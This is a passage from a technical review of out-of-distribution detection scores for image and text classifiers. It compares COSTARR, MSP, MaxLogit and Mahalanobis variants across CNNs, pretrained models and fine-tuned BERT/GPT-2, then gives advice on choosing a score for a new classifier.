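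Close alignment matters to the attenuation hypothesis because it makes an unusual value in a feature with a small weight a clearer sign of an unknown class. A score like COSTARR should therefore be most useful on networks with strong collapse. The correlations fit this prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of small weights.

They also built a predictor that uses eight measurements of collapse to recommend a shortlist of scores for a new network, without using any unknown images. They fitted it to the VGG-13 results and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. For each network, the table shows how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22, so smaller values are better.

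| Choice | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTM every time | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlists cut the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with CTM, but each contained about eight scores and was judged by whichever did best. Random shortlists, judged the same way, achieved more than half of that improvement in every group. An engineer would still need images of unknown classes to choose among the eight scores and get the full benefit. On fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did no better than random ones.

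The ImageNet networks provide better evidence for using F. On these networks, the Mahalanobis distance with normalised features was the best score in 34% of the tests, more often than any other score. The original distance was best in 6%. On the smaller datasets, the normalised version also usually beat the original, but it rarely reached the top group.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe an experiment by Krumpl and colleagues that varied only the training recipe. It compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, and again no detector was best for every version. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation, such as Mixup.

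### Networks pretrained on other data

Many engineers now start from a large pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. Zhang and colleagues tested two such networks, CLIP and DINOv2, with ImageNet as the known set. They used CLIP without further training, comparing each image with descriptions of the classes. To DINOv2, which was pretrained on images without labels, they added a linear classification layer. They compared both networks with an ordinary ImageNet classifier that had the same basic architecture.

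DINOv2 beat the ordinary classifier on both near and far unknowns. CLIP was clearly better on far unknowns, but its results on near ones were mixed. Zhang and colleagues used only MSP and MaxLogit with both models, so the tests don't show whether F would have added anything. The pretraining images may also have included objects from the "unknown" classes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested their predictor on linear classifiers built on self-supervised networks, and it failed for far unknowns. The relation they found in VGG-13 between collapse and the best score may therefore not hold for such networks.

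### Transfer to text

In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) applied COSTARR to text. They used abstracts from arXiv, a repository that sorts research papers into 176 subject categories. They randomly chose 132 categories as known and treated the other 44 as unknown. They then added a classification layer to each of two fairly small language models, BERT and GPT-2, and fine-tuned them to classify abstracts into the known categories.

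| Score | BERT, OOSA | BERT, AUOSCR | GPT-2, OOSA | GPT-2, AUOSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSTARR | 0.319 | 0.236 | 0.303 | 0.223 |
| MaxLogit | 0.319 | 0.233 | 0.311 | 0.236 |
| MSP | 0.320 | 0.251 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| Energy | 0.172 | 0.167 | 0.174 | 0.150 |

COSTARR did no better than MSP on either model. Yang and colleagues describe the differences between COSTARR, MaxLogit and MSP as insignificant, but they report no statistical test. If they used the whole collection of over two million papers, the test set contained about 200,000 abstracts, so MSP's lead of 1.5 to 2.7 points in AUOSCR is probably not due to the choice of test abstracts. A different division into known and unknown categories could still change the ranking of the methods.

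They attribute the poor results mainly to the models, which they call small and outdated. They also point out that an abstract from an unknown category, such as statistics, can look much like one from a known category, such as mathematics. In a preliminary experiment with only eight categories, BERT reached an OOSA of 0.752 and an AUOSCR of 0.682, so the number of categories seems to matter a lot.

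The OOSA values may barely measure how well the scores reject unknown classes. If a threshold accepts every abstract, OOSA is the share of test abstracts that the classifier names correctly, whichever score it uses. Yang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. MaxLogit had about the same OOSA at every threshold, which would happen if nearly all its scores were above 1 and the system rejected almost nothing. The OOSA of MSP and COSTARR fell substantially only at higher thresholds. The three scores may therefore have tied on BERT because their best thresholds accepted almost everything.

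The energy score's OOSA of 0.172 suggests the same problem. If it used the same predicted labels, a low enough threshold would have given it an OOSA of about 0.32 too. Its threshold was probably outside the useful range, although its low AUOSCR suggests that it also ranked the abstracts poorly.

The one advantage Yang and colleagues see for COSTARR on BERT and GPT-2 is that it works over a wider range of thresholds than MSP. But the width of that range depends on how the score is scaled. Taking the square root of MSP would move its drop from a threshold of about 0.2 to about 0.45 without changing how it ranks the abstracts.

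Closed-set accuracy isn't reported, but it can be roughly estimated for BERT. If the system accepted nearly everything and three-quarters of the test abstracts were from known categories, accuracy was about 0.32/0.75, or 43%. Dividing AUOSCR by accuracy gives the chance that a correctly classified known abstract scores above a random unknown one. This would be about 0.55 for COSTARR and 0.59 for MSP, compared with 0.5 for random scoring. None of the scores separated known from unknown abstracts well.

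A null result under these conditions is weak evidence against the attenuation hypothesis. If more than half of the known abstracts are mislabelled, COSTARR compares most of them with the average of the wrong category, so even a good similarity measure is unlikely to help. F may also contain little information that distinguishes the categories.

The result does count against using COSTARR on a weak text classifier, since the simpler MSP did slightly better. A fairer test of the hypothesis would use a highly accurate text classifier, select thresholds over the full range of each score, and include a similarity computed from F alone.

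### Choosing a score for a new classifier

The detection score that ranks first in a published comparison may not rank first on a new classifier. The safest starting point is to compute both MSP and MaxLogit, which need no stored training features. MSP is especially worth checking if the classifier was trained with Mixup or has low accuracy.

Which feature-based scores to try next depends on the expected unknowns and the network. For a convolutional network that will mostly be given new classes in familiar kinds of picture, these comparisons give no strong reason to expect F to help. If unfamiliar kinds of picture are the main concern, ViM or a similarity to the class averages is worth trying. For a transformer, the relative or normalised Mahalanobis distance is a better candidate than ASH.

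The engineer should then choose based on a test with their own images. For a classifier of stream insects, they could leave several species out of training, use some of them to tune the scores and set the threshold, and use the others to compare the results. The test should also include images of known species in poor light or partly out of focus, because a score that rejects those would be of little use at a stream. The test should measure OOSA or AUOSCR as well as AUROC.
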